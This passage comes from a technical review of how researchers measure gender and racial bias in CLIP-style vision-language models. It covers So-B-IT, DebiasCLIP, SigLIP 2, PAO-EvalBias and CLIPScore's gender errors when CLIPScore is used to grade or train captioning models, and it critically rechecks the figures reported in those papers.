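The value of d also understates the imbalance a user would see in a photo search. The following examples assume that the collection has equal numbers of women and men and that the similarities follow a bell curve of the same width for each gender. With a d of 1, a randomly chosen woman's portrait is closer to the caption than a randomly chosen man's about 79% of the time. But a search displays only the top of the ranking, where the imbalance is much greater. In a collection of 100,000 portraits, about 99 of the 100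 closest to the caption would show women. Even with a d of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, about 66 would.

### From fusion models to the first audits of CLIP

In 2020, before CLIP existed, Ross and colleagues used the word test on fusion models to see whether a picture that contradicts a stereotype weakens the association. They computed the embeddings for "man" and the occupations alongside pictures of men in those occupations, and did the same for "woman" with pictures of women. The effect size for occupations fell only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.79 in VisualBERT and from 1.80 to 1.77 in ViLBERT.

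Ross and colleagues concluded that the bias came mostly from language, though the choice of pictures mattered a great deal in one comparison. VisualBERT's effect size was 0.91 with pictures found through Google and -0.07 with photographs from COCO.

OpenAI tested CLIP with occupation words in the paper that introduced the model, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same experiments. OpenAI gave CLIP photographs of Members of Congress and a list of 300 occupations, and recorded every occupation whose probability exceeded a threshold. Researchers get such probabilities from a contrastive model by rescaling its similarity scores so that they add up to 100% over the list.

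At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both genders included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman", which suit the pictures. At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split over 300 labels would give each 0.33%, so a label at 0.5% is only slightly above an even share. Such labels would do little harm in a system that displays only the best match, but they could appear in one that attaches dozens of tags to every picture.

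Agarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a list of all the labels that the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men, and only four occupations more often to women: newscaster, television presenter, newsreader and judge. Labels for hair and appearance, such as "blonde", also went mostly to women.

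When the threshold fell from 4% to 0.5%, the labels most typical of men changed to words such as "suit" and "tie", probably because "executive" and "military person", which had appeared only for men at 4%, now appeared for women as well. Depending on the threshold, a researcher using the same model and photographs could therefore conclude either that CLIP describes men by their jobs or that it describes them by their clothes. An average similarity does not depend on a threshold, which is one reason to prefer d(*c*).

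### The 374 words of So-B-IT

The 2021 audits used labels that were already available. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a list specifically to test for bias, the Social Bias Implications Taxonomy, or So-B-IT. They took words from lists in earlier research on language models and image captioning, choosing those they thought could do harm if a model associated them with one gender or race. They then used GPT-3.5 to generate more words and kept about 40% of them. They acknowledge that their choices lean towards Western concerns.

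So-B-IT contains 374 words. The paper's abstract counts ten categories, but the published list has nine: appearance, behaviour, education and wealth, criminal justice, healthcare, portrayal in the media, politics, religion and occupation. Occupation is the longest, with more than 160 entries, including "CEO" and "lexicographer". So-B-IT can reveal a link between an occupation and gender, but it has no stereotype label to compare that link with, because nobody surveyed the public about which occupations are stereotyped.

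Hamidieh and colleagues used the training portion of FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face photographs with roughly equal numbers for each gender and for seven racial groups. They turned each noun into the caption "a photo of a (noun)" and each adjective into "a photo of a (adjective) person". For each caption, they retrieved the 100 closest photographs and counted the women and men. They also computed a standardised difference between each group and everyone else, which is d(*c*) for women against men.

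To summarise the counts, they used normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the 100 pictures are spread over the groups. For two genders, where *p* is the share of women, it is:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

| Women among the 100 pictures | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 0.72 |
| 95 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0 |

A low value means a strong skew. Small imbalances barely change the value, which is reasonable with 100 pictures, since chance would often produce 45 or 55 women. The value also doesn't depend on which gender is overrepresented, so 80 women and 80 men both give 0.72. A category's score is the average over its words, and a word that returns only women does not cancel out one that returns only men.

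Hamidieh and colleagues tested four models: OpenAI's original CLIP, an OpenCLIP model trained on public web data, a version of CLIP trained on pictures of faces, and DebiasCLIP, which other researchers had modified to reduce gender bias. Gender skew was by far the greatest for occupations. OpenCLIP had the most gender skew and the least racial skew.

In OpenCLIP, the pictures closest to "maid" and "homemaker" mostly showed women, while those closest to "farmer" and "CEO" mostly showed men. The training captions that Hamidieh and colleagues examined had similar pronoun imbalances. The results also varied by race within each gender, which a score for gender alone would miss. More than half of the pictures for "homemaker" showed Indian women, who make up about one fourteenth of a collection balanced over seven races and two genders. The pictures for "CEO" showed White men, and those for "farmer"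 showed Indian men.

The occupation words with the highest scores are poor evidence of stereotyping because their meanings include a gender. They were "delivery man", with a standardised difference of 0.95 towards men, and "princess", with 1.09 towards women. A model that has learned what "princess" means should place it closer to women. The published list does not include "princess", though it does include "actress", "waitress", "policeman" and "handyman". Gendered words like these are too few to explain the high skew of the whole category, but researchers measuring stereotypes should remove them.

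Some occupations may also have no good match among the faces. A search for "geologist" returns 100 portraits even if none resembles what the model has learned about geologists, and small differences in similarity then determine which ones. To check for this, Hamidieh and colleagues propose comparing the average similarity of a word's closest pictures with the same figure for the 10,000 most common English words. A result of 75% means the word matches the faces better than three quarters of those words do. Reporting this percentage beside each occupation's skew would show which results rest on weak matches.

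They argue that any association must come from the model because the photographs contain only faces. This is mostly right, but a close-up can still include make-up, a collar or a headscarf. Women and men differ in clothing and make-up in most collections, so CLIP may be responding to these as well as to the face. Crowd workers supplied the gender and race labels, so the test measures perceived gender.

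### Racial skew after the removal of gender skew

DebiasCLIP adds learned vectors to each text query. Its developers trained these vectors against a second network that infers gender, to reduce the gender information in the image-text similarities. In the So-B-IT test, DebiasCLIP had the least gender skew of the four models but the most racial skew.

Hamidieh and colleagues examined this more closely with words that the original CLIP tied strongly to men. For "ambitious" and "rich", DebiasCLIP reduced the difference between women and men, mainly for White people. The original CLIP linked these words most strongly with East Asian people, but DebiasCLIP linked them much more strongly with White people. For "terrorist", the gender difference among Middle Eastern people grew because the link with men strengthened and the link with women weakened.

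A plausible explanation is that a model with less access to one visible trait relies more on others. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing, because the two models also differ in patch size. The original CLIP in this experiment divides each picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while DebiasCLIP is based on a version with patches of 16 by 16. That version may already have had some of the racial skew, and testing it without debiasing would show whether it did. Without that test, the result is a good reason to check for racial bias whenever someone reduces gender bias, but weak evidence that reducing gender bias causes racial bias.

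### Occupations, pay and the workforce

Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, compared CLIP's associations against labour statistics. They searched Google for "man" and "woman" in the main languages of nine regions, with the search location set to a country in each region, and collected 70 pictures per word and region, or 1,260 in total. They then used CLIP to find the best match for each picture from a list of 100 occupations.

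The most frequent choices for men were chief executive officer, musician, hairdresser, filmmaker and engineer. For women, they were beautician, housekeeper, jewellery maker, librarian and student. The choices for women were much more concentrated, with beautician and housekeeper making up 43% of them.

Mandal and colleagues then gave each chosen occupation an association score and compared the scores with American data. Occupations that CLIP linked more strongly with men tended to have higher median pay (a correlation of 0.68) and a smaller share of women (-0.78). Taken separately, median pay accounts for about 46% of the variation in the scores and the share of women for about 61%.

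The pictures determine which occupations enter the analysis, but the association score comes from CLIP's text encoder alone. As in the original word test, the score compares how strongly a word is associated with words such as "he" and "father" and with words such as "she" and "mother". The correlations therefore reflect how CLIP represents words, and a score based on portraits could give a different result. The correlation with pay is also not separate evidence. Occupations with more women tend to be paid less, so CLIP's scores would correlate with pay even if it had learned only which jobs women do.

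The effect sizes are less reliable. Mandal and colleagues give 1.96 for occupations and 0.21 for adjectives in the text, but 1.47 and 0.94 in their table. The effect sizes also don't show how small the raw differences are. Among the most common labels, "feminine" was the adjective most strongly linked to women, and its score was only -0.007.

### Recognition gaps, concept by concept

All of these tests use pictures that do not show the occupation, whereas Hall and colleagues measured gaps in recognizing things that are in the picture. They argue for reporting each concept separately because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out in the average.

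They also compared the gaps with an older text-only word embedding trained on Google News. For many concepts, CLIP performed better on pictures of the gender that the word embedding associated with the concept. They suggest that language may contribute to the gaps. The agreement is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because news text and CLIP's training pictures both reflect real differences between men and women, such as men wearing most neckties. Either the words or the pictures in CLIP's training could therefore have produced the agreement.

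Hall, Gustafson and colleagues found in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, a later version of the study, that annotators had labelled halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as neckties. Women wear these swimsuits more often than men do, so the mistake lowers a model's measured accuracy on women when it correctly reports no necktie.

Another weakness of average precision is that it depends on how common a concept is. Suppose a model detects 90% of the neckties in pictures of either gender and wrongly detects a necktie in 5% of the pictures without one. If 30% of the men's pictures contain a necktie, about 89% of the model's detections for men are correct. If only 3% of the women's pictures contain one, the figure for women is about 36%. Precision differs by more than 50 percentage points even though the model's error rates are the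 same for both genders. Hall and colleagues' minimum of 50 pictures per gender does not equalise the share of women's and men's pictures that contain an object, so some of their gaps may reflect how often each gender appears with it.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) found a similar pattern for occupations, which are closer to the stereotypes in the word lists than Hall and colleagues' mixture of everyday objects. CLIP recognised male lawyers much more accurately than female ones, but recognised legal secretaries of both genders accurately. The gap was generally larger in occupations with a higher share of men in the workforce, such as chief executive and security guard, so a list mainly of occupations dominated by women could make CLIP look nearly unbiased.

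### How large a difference chance produces

Averaging the absolute sizes of the gaps prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out. But chance differences don't cancel out either, so even an unbiased model gets an average above zero. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues address this problem in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*. They tested four CLIP-style models with 220 face photographs, half of women and half of men, and used two procedures that other audits could adopt.

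Konavoor and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate how much a score depends on the particular photographs. They drew 110 photographs at random from the 110 of women, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They did the same for men, then recalculated the score. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

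The other procedure shuffles the gender labels. The researcher pools all 220 faces, splits them at random into two groups of 110 and computes the average absolute score again. The groups no longer correspond to women and men, so any remaining difference is due to chance. If a caption's similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02, the average chance difference is about 0.002, and a measured difference of 0.02 is roughly nine times as large.

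For the four models, the observed average was 1.84 to 2.00 times the average from shuffled labels. Testing whether this is statistically significant requires counting how many shuffles reached the observed value. The ratio alone is not enough, because every phrase uses the same faces and one unlucky split can shift many scores together.

The study's design is sound, but its figures for categories of work are unreliable. A bootstrap interval should normally contain its estimate, since the resampled results cluster around that estimate, but five of the six published intervals do not. The estimate for cognitive labour, for example, is -0.410, while the interval runs from -0.184 to -0.008. For domestic labour, the estimate is 1.180, and the interval's bounds are in the wrong order, from 0.097 to 0.080. The number of phrases is also unclear, because the text describes 150 and a table lists 320.

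The category estimates even conflict with the study's own examples. They link domestic labour to men and technical labour to women, but the phrases most strongly linked to men include "engineer" and "mechanic", and those most strongly linked to women include "caregiver".

### Newer contrastive models

Most of the models in these audits date from 2021 and 2022. Google's SigLIP family, a common successor to CLIP, uses a different training objective. In *SigLIP 2* (2025), its developers measured how often the models matched random pictures with "men" rather than "women". A model without a preference would choose each half of the time. One version of the original SigLIP chose "men" about 85.5% of the time, a deviation of 35.5 points from half. For SigLIP 2 at the same size and resolution, the deviation was 7.3 points.

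This is a large improvement, and the developers had filtered the training data to reduce gender imbalances. But the test measures a general preference for one gender, not a link between gender and a particular concept. A model could choose "men" and "women" equally often overall while matching every nurse with "women" and every engineer with "men".

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, introduced the filtering method and measured both kinds of bias. They call the general preference representation bias and the link with particular concepts association bias. To measure association bias, they had each model choose between an occupation's name and an empty caption for pictures of women and men:

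association bias = mean of |P(occupation | men) − P(occupation | women)| over all occupations

They trained more than 150 models, some on the original data and some on data with balanced genders and no correlation between gender and occupation. The balanced data reduced both representation bias and association bias. When they also removed correlations between gender and related concepts such as "computer" and "briefcase", representation bias fell further, but association bias was worse than with the simpler balancing. They suggest that the extra constraints competed with the original ones.

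Representation bias depended mainly on the data used last in training, even if this was only 10% of the training, while association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. A short final stage on balanced data can therefore remove most of a model's general preference for men but leave many of its links between occupations and gender.

For this reason, the drop from 35.5 to 7.3 points cannot establish that SigLIP 2 has weaker occupational associations. Its developers did apply the part of the method that targets occupations, but their other fairness results concern accuracy by household income and region, and these barely improved. Testing SigLIP 2 with So-B-IT's occupation words and FairFace would show directly whether its occupational associations are weaker.

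Recent audits that use occupation words have tested only older models. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), whose title describes two of the associations it found, uses the template "Photo of a (professional)" for healthcare professions. It tests two of OpenAI's original CLIP models and two OpenCLIP models trained on public web data. The results still matter because these models remain in use, but they are little evidence of how SigLIP 2 behaves.

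*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, using words for crime and character traits, and concluded that all three had more gender bias than their English-only counterparts. The paper's tables do not support such a general claim. The text gives one of the models, NLLB-CLIP, a gender score of 2.58 for crime words in English, but the table by language lists 2.58 as the score for race and 0.07 as the score for gender.

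Larger models do not necessarily have less bias. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models from 16 families. The rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition; 0.48 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces used to test for a single bias; and only 0.05 on UrbanCars, which combines several biases. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to a model's accuracy on the group it recognised worst than model size was. Neither bias test uses occupation words, so researchers still have to measure each newer or larger model's gender associations with words such as "nurse" and "engineer".

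## PAO-EvalBias and the scoring of captions

CLIP's associations can also affect models that do not contain CLIP, because researchers use it to score their output. Captioning models write short descriptions of pictures, and developers score these captions to compare models or train them further. If CLIP does the scoring and links "nurse" with women, a caption that correctly calls a nurse a man may score lower than one that calls him a woman. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics*, measured how often this happens. Their test set, PAO-EvalBias, covers professions, activities and objects.

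### How CLIPScore grades a caption

Older scores compare a model's caption with reference captions that people wrote for the same picture. BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr do this mainly by matching words and short phrases, while SPICE compares the objects and relations in the captions. Reference captions cost money to collect, and a good caption that uses unusual words can get a low score.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, did without references. Their score needs only the picture and the caption:

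CLIPScore(*c*, *v*) = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0)

Here *v* is CLIP's embedding of the picture, and *c* is its embedding of the caption with "A photo depicts" added to the front. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative similarity, and most values lay between 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. For example, a similarity of 0.28 becomes a score of 0.70. The multiplication does not change which of two captions scores higher.

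CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 51.2 with one set of expert caption ratings, where 100 would be perfect agreement, compared with 43.9 for CIDEr and 30.8 for BLEU-4. Hessel and colleagues also replaced one noun in correct captions with a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIPScore ranked the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time. They warned that the score reflects biases in CLIP's training data. They also suggested that developers might use it as a reward for training captioning models, which could pass those biases on to new models.

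Researchers still use CLIPScore. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which presents a model for describing traffic scenes, includes it among its evaluation metrics.

### The 181 concepts

Qiu and colleagues named three earlier sources, which overlap heavily. All 52 activities and 13 of the 90 professions come from VL-Bias, the collection introduced in *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) used 83 professions to test image generators in *DALL-Eval*. *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022), another study of image generators, used 25 professions, all of which are on the new list.

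The origin of the 39 objects is less clear. Suit, tie, scarf, apron, makeup and piercing match or nearly match objects in the 2022 study of ethical interventions. That study also mentions objects in the work of Cho and colleagues, so many of the remaining 33 may come from an early version of *DALL-Eval*. Eight of the 39 also appear in Srinivasan and Bisk's tests: suit, briefcase, beer, wine, purse, apron, cat and cigar.

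Several entries are ambiguous. A bat can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, punch can be a drink or a blow, and junk can refer to almost anything. An aviator can be a pilot or a pair of sunglasses, and a printer can be a person or a machine. The list of objects also includes golf, which is a game, and "healthy", which is an adjective. The object template turns them into "a woman with a golf" and "a woman with a healthy", which hardly anyone would write as captions.

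The professions include near-duplicates, such as telephonist and telephone operator, or police and police officer. If CLIP treats both members of a pair alike, one association counts twice in the percentage of biased professions.

The list also has no stereotype labels. The VL-Bias survey covered the activities, but workers agreed on a stereotype for only 19 of the 52. Qiu and colleagues did not survey anyone about the professions and objects, so the test can show that CLIPScore differs between women and men for a concept, but not whether the difference matches a stereotype.

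### Finding and checking the pictures

Qiu and colleagues searched Google and Bing for pictures using captions such as "a woman who is a plumber" and "a man who is a plumber". They give a target of 250 pictures per word, but the final counts, such as 233 women and 246 men for "accountant", are closer to 250 per caption. They then added the pictures from VL-Bias.

Annotators removed duplicates and pictures that did not fit the caption. Two of them first judged the same 100 pictures and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). A single annotator then checked each remaining picture. The final collection has 98,213 pictures, with labels that record perceived gender.

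Most concepts have around 200 pictures or more for each gender, but some are very uneven:

| Concept | Pictures of women | Pictures of men |
|---|---|---|
| porter | 6 | 188 |
| animator | 37 | 25 |
| mechanic | 40 | 620 |
| bacon | 130 | 46 |
| police | 151 | 984 |
| nurse | 595 | 260 |
| standing | 1,230 | 2,558 |

The test calculates a separate accuracy for each gender, so uneven numbers of pictures do not by themselves favour either one. However, accuracies based on few pictures are much less certain. With six pictures of women porters, a single error lowers the accuracy by 17 percentage points.

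### The correct caption against the wrong one

For each picture, the test compares two captions that differ only in the gendered word. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a male nurse, the correct caption, "a man who is a nurse", had a CLIPScore of 0.670, and the wrong one, "a woman who is a nurse", had 0.712. Dividing these scores by 2.5 gives cosine similarities of 0.268 and 0.285, so a difference of only 0.017 produced the error.

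Qiu and colleagues then calculated an accuracy for each concept and gender:

accuracy(*concept*, *gender*) = pictures on which the correct caption scores higher / all pictures of that concept and gender

They called a concept "woman-biased" if accuracy was significantly higher on pictures of women, and "man-biased" if it was significantly higher on pictures of men. They tested significance with the bootstrap, at a threshold of 5%.

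Suppose the collection has 200 pictures of women who are gardeners and 200 of men who are. CLIPScore gives "a woman who is a gardener" a higher score than "a man who is a gardener" for 170 of the women's pictures, an accuracy of 85%. It scores the correct caption higher for 196 of the men's pictures, or 98%. Accuracy is higher for men in practically every bootstrap sample, so "gardener" is man-biased. If a captioning model described every woman as a man and every man as a woman, CLIPScore would give the wrong caption the higher score for 30 of the women but only 4 of the men.

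Both captions contain the word "gardener", so CLIP does not have to recognise gardening to get the answer right. The accuracy measures how well it recognises the person's gender when the concept is present. Hall and colleagues' recognition gaps instead come from testing whether a model could find the object itself, such as a necktie. If CLIP has learned to associate gardening with men, the tools and soil in the picture may still pull the image's embedding towards "a man who is a gardener", even when the person is a woman.

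Comparing two captions for the same picture also removes one source of noise. Zhang and colleagues found that the probability of "shopping" could vary more among photographs of one gender than between the genders, because the backgrounds differed. In PAO-EvalBias, a background that makes the concept easier to recognise tends to raise the scores of both captions. A background that CLIP associates with one gender still affects the comparison, as does anything that hides the person's face or hair.

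### Two thirds of the concepts

CLIPScore was the only score in the main comparison that relied on a pretrained model. The comparison also included the five older scores and a combination that Qiu and colleagues proposed as a remedy.

| Category | CLIPScore | BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE | CLIPScore plus CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 65.88% | 0% | 0% |
| Activities | 69.23% | 0% | 0% |
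| Objects | 66.67% | 0% | 0% |
| All concepts | 67.05% | 0% | 0% |

The clearest woman-biased examples were makeup artist, washing and necklace. The clearest man-biased ones were miner, praying and basketball.

The zeros for the older scores follow from the design, because each reference caption contains the correct gendered word, as in "a photo of a man who is a nurse". The correct caption therefore always shares more words with the reference. Calculating these scores doesn't require recognising anyone's gender, since the reference already includes it.

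Chance cannot explain the result for CLIPScore. The percentages correspond to 56 of 85 professions, 36 of 52 activities and 26 of 39 objects, or 118 of 176 concepts. (Five of the 90 professions are evidently missing from the calculation.) At a 5% threshold, an unbiased score would produce about nine false positives in 176 tests.

The exact share is much less certain. An appendix table of the biased concepts lists only 101 (47 professions, 29 activities and 25 objects), which would be 57% of 176.

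Qiu and colleagues also repeated the analysis without 15 concepts that had uneven picture counts, including porter, mechanic, standing and bacon. The overall share of biased concepts fell to 50.86%, and the share for objects fell from 66.67% to 48.72%. Removing these concepts cannot explain the drop for objects, because bacon was the only object among them. At most, the number of biased objects would have fallen from 26 of 39 to 25 of 38, or about 66%. The reported 48.72% matches 19 out of 39 but no whole number out of 38, so something else must have changed between the two analyses. The safest conclusion is that CLIPScore's accuracy differs by gender for roughly half to two thirds of the concepts.

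The share also depends on how many pictures each concept has, because a concept counts as biased whenever the difference is significant, whatever its size. Suppose the accuracy is 97% for women and 98.5% for men. With 200 pictures of each gender, the difference is about one standard error and far from significant. With as many pictures as "standing" has, it is about 2.8 standard errors, and the concept counts as man-biased. "Standing" and "sitting", the two activities with the most pictures, are both classed as man-biased. A larger collection would therefore probably raise the share of biased concepts even if CLIP stayed the same.

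Very small samples can also make the bootstrap misleading. If CLIPScore got all six women porters right and 184 of the 188 men, every resample of the women would have an accuracy of 100%. The women's accuracy would be higher than the men's in about 98% of the resamples, and "porter" would count as woman-biased. But a score with a true accuracy of 80% on women porters would get six out of six right about a quarter of the time.

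### Why "soldier" and "gun" are woman-biased

Many of the named concepts fit gender stereotypes. Engineer, electrician, plumber and builder are man-biased, and secretary, receptionist, hairdresser and flight attendant are woman-biased. But soldier, surgeon, executive, gun, cigar and beer are also woman-biased, and perfume and hugging are man-biased. Briefcase and beer are woman-biased here, but in Srinivasan and Bisk's test of VL-BERT, photographs of men raised their probabilities more than photographs of women did.

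A general preference for the word "woman" could explain part of this. Of the 101 named concepts, 69 are woman-biased. If CLIP placed any caption with "woman" 0.006 closer to a picture than the same caption with "man", and a gun in the picture shifted the comparison by 0.002 towards "man", the net preference would still be 0.004 towards "woman". CLIPScore would then make more errors on men with guns than on women with guns, and "gun" would count as woman-biased even though CLIP links guns with men.

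The pictures may also contribute. An image search for "a woman with a gun" may return mostly posed portraits, while one for "a man with a gun" may return more people in helmets or at a distance. Gender would then be easier to recognise in the women's pictures for reasons unrelated to what CLIP has learned about guns.

Researchers could address both problems with a simple control: grade the same pictures with the captions "a woman" and "a man", leaving out the concept, and subtract that difference in accuracy from the one they measured. Any remaining difference would be due to the word "gun" in the caption. However, this control would also remove any effect of the gun in the picture, which is part of the association. Comparing pictures of the same people with and without the object would preserve that effect.

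Without such controls, the direction of a single result is hard to interpret. The test does show that CLIPScore penalises captions that give the wrong gender less reliably for some groups of people than for others, which affects how captions are graded whatever the cause.

### Grading a captioning model's mistakes

Qiu and colleagues next tested whether CLIPScore would give a higher score to a model that makes gender errors than to one that does not. They used FIBER, a captioning model pretrained on 10 million image-text pairs and then trained on COCO captions. On PAO-EvalBias, FIBER named the wrong gender for 6.3% of the pictures, and its accuracy differed significantly by gender for 58.6% of the concepts.

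They created a corrected version by rule. If FIBER had written "man" for a picture of a woman, and the caption had no female word in it, they replaced "man" with "woman", and they did the reverse for pictures of men. CLIPScore gave the original and corrected captions the same average, 66.2 on a scale of 100. When they compared the captions picture by picture, the original scored higher more often:

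| Category | Original caption scores higher | Corrected caption scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| Activities | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| Objects | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| All | 53.7% | 46.3% |

These percentages must refer only to the pictures whose captions changed, since identical captions would tie. FIBER probably made most of its errors on pictures in which gender is hard to recognise, such as a welder behind a mask, and CLIP may find the same pictures difficult. A result near 50% on these pictures is compatible with much higher accuracy over the whole collection. It is still a serious failure for a score, because these are the pictures on which the two versions differ. A developer who used CLIPScore to choose between the versions would see no benefit from correcting the errors.

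On COCO, CLIPScore was again almost the same for the original and corrected captions, at 76.3 and 76.2. CIDEr rose from 132.2 to 147.0, helped by reference captions that named the gender.

"Biased" has a broad meaning in this experiment because the rule corrected every gender error it could, including errors that went against a stereotype, such as calling a female nurse a man. To test whether CLIPScore favours stereotyped errors in particular, researchers would have to separate them from other gender errors.

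### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Qiu and colleagues had FIBER write five captions for each picture and used CLIPScore as the reward. For the male nurse described earlier, a caption with "woman" would score 0.712 and the same caption with "man" 0.670, so training would make FIBER more likely to call him a woman.

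After this training on PAO-EvalBias, FIBER's average CLIPScore rose from 69.7 to 72.7, but its gender error rate also rose, from 6.3% to 6.8%. The 95% confidence intervals for the two error rates, 6.07% to 6.52% and 6.58% to 7.03%, do not overlap. Across the whole collection, about 490 more pictures were captioned with the wrong gender. The share of biased concepts rose from 58.6% to 61.3%, or five more of the 181 concepts.

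The effect is therefore real but small. An increase in the total number of errors also does not show that the new errors follow stereotypes. A captioning model could make more gender errors of all kinds because CLIPScore penalizes them only slightly.

On COCO, Qiu and colleagues compared three rewards:

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Gender errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 75.4 | 128.6 | 1.4% |
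| CLIPScore | 77.6 | 130.9 | 1.6% |
| CIDEr | 75.3 | 142.2 | 1.2% |
| CLIPScore plus CIDEr | 76.6 | 143.4 | 1.3% |

The paper's text calls the rise from 1.4% to 1.6% significant, but its results table does not mark it as significant, and the confidence intervals mostly overlap (0.92% to 1.88% before training and 1.12% to 2.08% after). All four error rates lie within the first interval. The rewards rank in the order one would expect if CLIPScore passed on its bias, but the COCO experiment is too small to confirm this.

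### Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore

The proposed remedy is to add CIDEr and CLIPScore without rescaling either. For the male nurse, CIDEr gives the correct caption 7.00 and the wrong one 3.00. Adding the CLIPScores of 0.67 and 0.71 gives 7.67 and 3.71, so the correct caption now scores much higher. CIDEr's difference is about 95 times as large as CLIPScore's, so CLIPScore has almost no effect on the decision, and CIDEr takes the correct gender from the reference. This explains why the combination has no biased concepts in the main test.

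The combination is also better at ordinary caption grading. Its rank correlation with the expert ratings was 53.8, compared with 51.5 for CLIPScore alone and 43.9 for CIDEr alone. Adding SPICE to CLIPScore instead of CIDEr raised the correlation to 55.1, while adding BLEU-4 lowered it slightly, to 51.3. These ratings measure the overall quality of captions, so they show that the combination does not make ordinary grading worse, but they are not evidence about gender bias.

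The main drawback of adding CIDEr to CLIPScore is that it requires reference captions, which CLIPScore was designed to avoid. Some uses have no suitable references. Hessel and colleagues tested scores on descriptions that make pictures on Twitter accessible to blind users, with the text of the tweet as a makeshift reference. CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings was 48.4, while the best score that relied only on references reached 15, less than the length of the description alone. Adding CIDEr would help little there, even though a wrong gender in such a description could mislead someone who cannot see the picture.

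The remedy also depends on the reference captions giving the correct gender. If everyone who captioned a photograph wrote "a person cooking", CIDEr can't separate "man" from "woman", so CLIPScore determines which caption scores higher. If they guessed the gender from a stereotype, CIDEr gives higher scores to captions that repeat the guess.

Hessel and colleagues also use references in RefCLIPScore, the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's highest cosine similarity to any reference. Its correlation with the expert ratings was 53.0, close to that of the combination with CIDEr. A reference with the correct gendered word should help, but it may help much less than with direct word matching because RefCLIPScore compares the captions through CLIP's text embeddings.

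Developers could also replace the model that does the grading. Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of the original CLIP. Cho and colleagues compared this version with BLIP-2, a later model that answers questions about pictures, to choose a model for recognising the gender of people in generated pictures. On photographs with gender labels, BLIP-2 was right 82% of the time and CLIP 66%. A grader that makes fewer gender errors has less room for a large difference between women and men, though its remaining errors could still fall mainly on one gender.

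Using a larger CLIP model may not be enough to remove the bias. Ghate and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models and found that training data predicted bias best and that architecture had little effect. PAO-EvalBias's results for ViT-B/32 are therefore a poor guide to a model with different training data, and a caption score built on a newer model has to be tested again.

### VLStereoSet and the choice of three captions

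PAO-EvalBias changes the gender in the caption and keeps the concept, whereas *VLStereoSet* (Zhou, Lai and Jiang, 2022) keeps the person and changes how the caption describes them. For a photograph of an aggressive-looking girl, the model might choose among "My sister is caring", "My sister is rude" and "My sister is hi". The first caption fits a stereotype, the second contradicts it and the third is meaningless. If the model chooses "caring" although the picture shows rudeness, the stereotype appears to have influenced the choice more than the picture did.

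The captions come from StereoSet, a text-only test for which crowd workers wrote stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and irrelevant words about groups of people. Zhou and colleagues searched Google for pictures that matched the anti-stereotypical sentences. Two workers judged which sentence each picture fitted, and the researchers kept a picture only if both agreed. The final set has 1,028 pictures, half stereotypical and half anti-stereotypical, and covers gender, profession, race and religion.

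VLStereoSet's profession category tests stereotypes about people in a given profession, not links between professions and gender. One item, for example, contrasts a "rushed" delivery man with a "thoughtful" one. The gender category tests personality traits rather than jobs, activities or belongings. VLStereoSet therefore complements PAO-EvalBias but cannot confirm its findings for individual concepts.

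Zhou and colleagues defined three scores. The relevance score is the percentage of all pictures for which the model ranks at least one meaningful caption above the meaningless one. The bias score is the percentage of anti-stereotypical pictures for which it chooses the stereotypical caption. The third score combines them as a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × relevance × (100 − bias) / (relevance + 100 − bias)

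| Model | Bias | Relevance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.72 | 88.04 | 67.15 |
| ViLT | 41.65 | 86.94 | 69.83 |
| VisualBERT | 38.91 | 85.31 | 71.20 |
| LXMERT | 37.35 | 74.22 | 67.94 |
| Random choice | 33.33 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| ALBEF | 32.30 | 85.21 | 75.46 |
| FLAVA | 28.79 | 60.70 | 65.53 |

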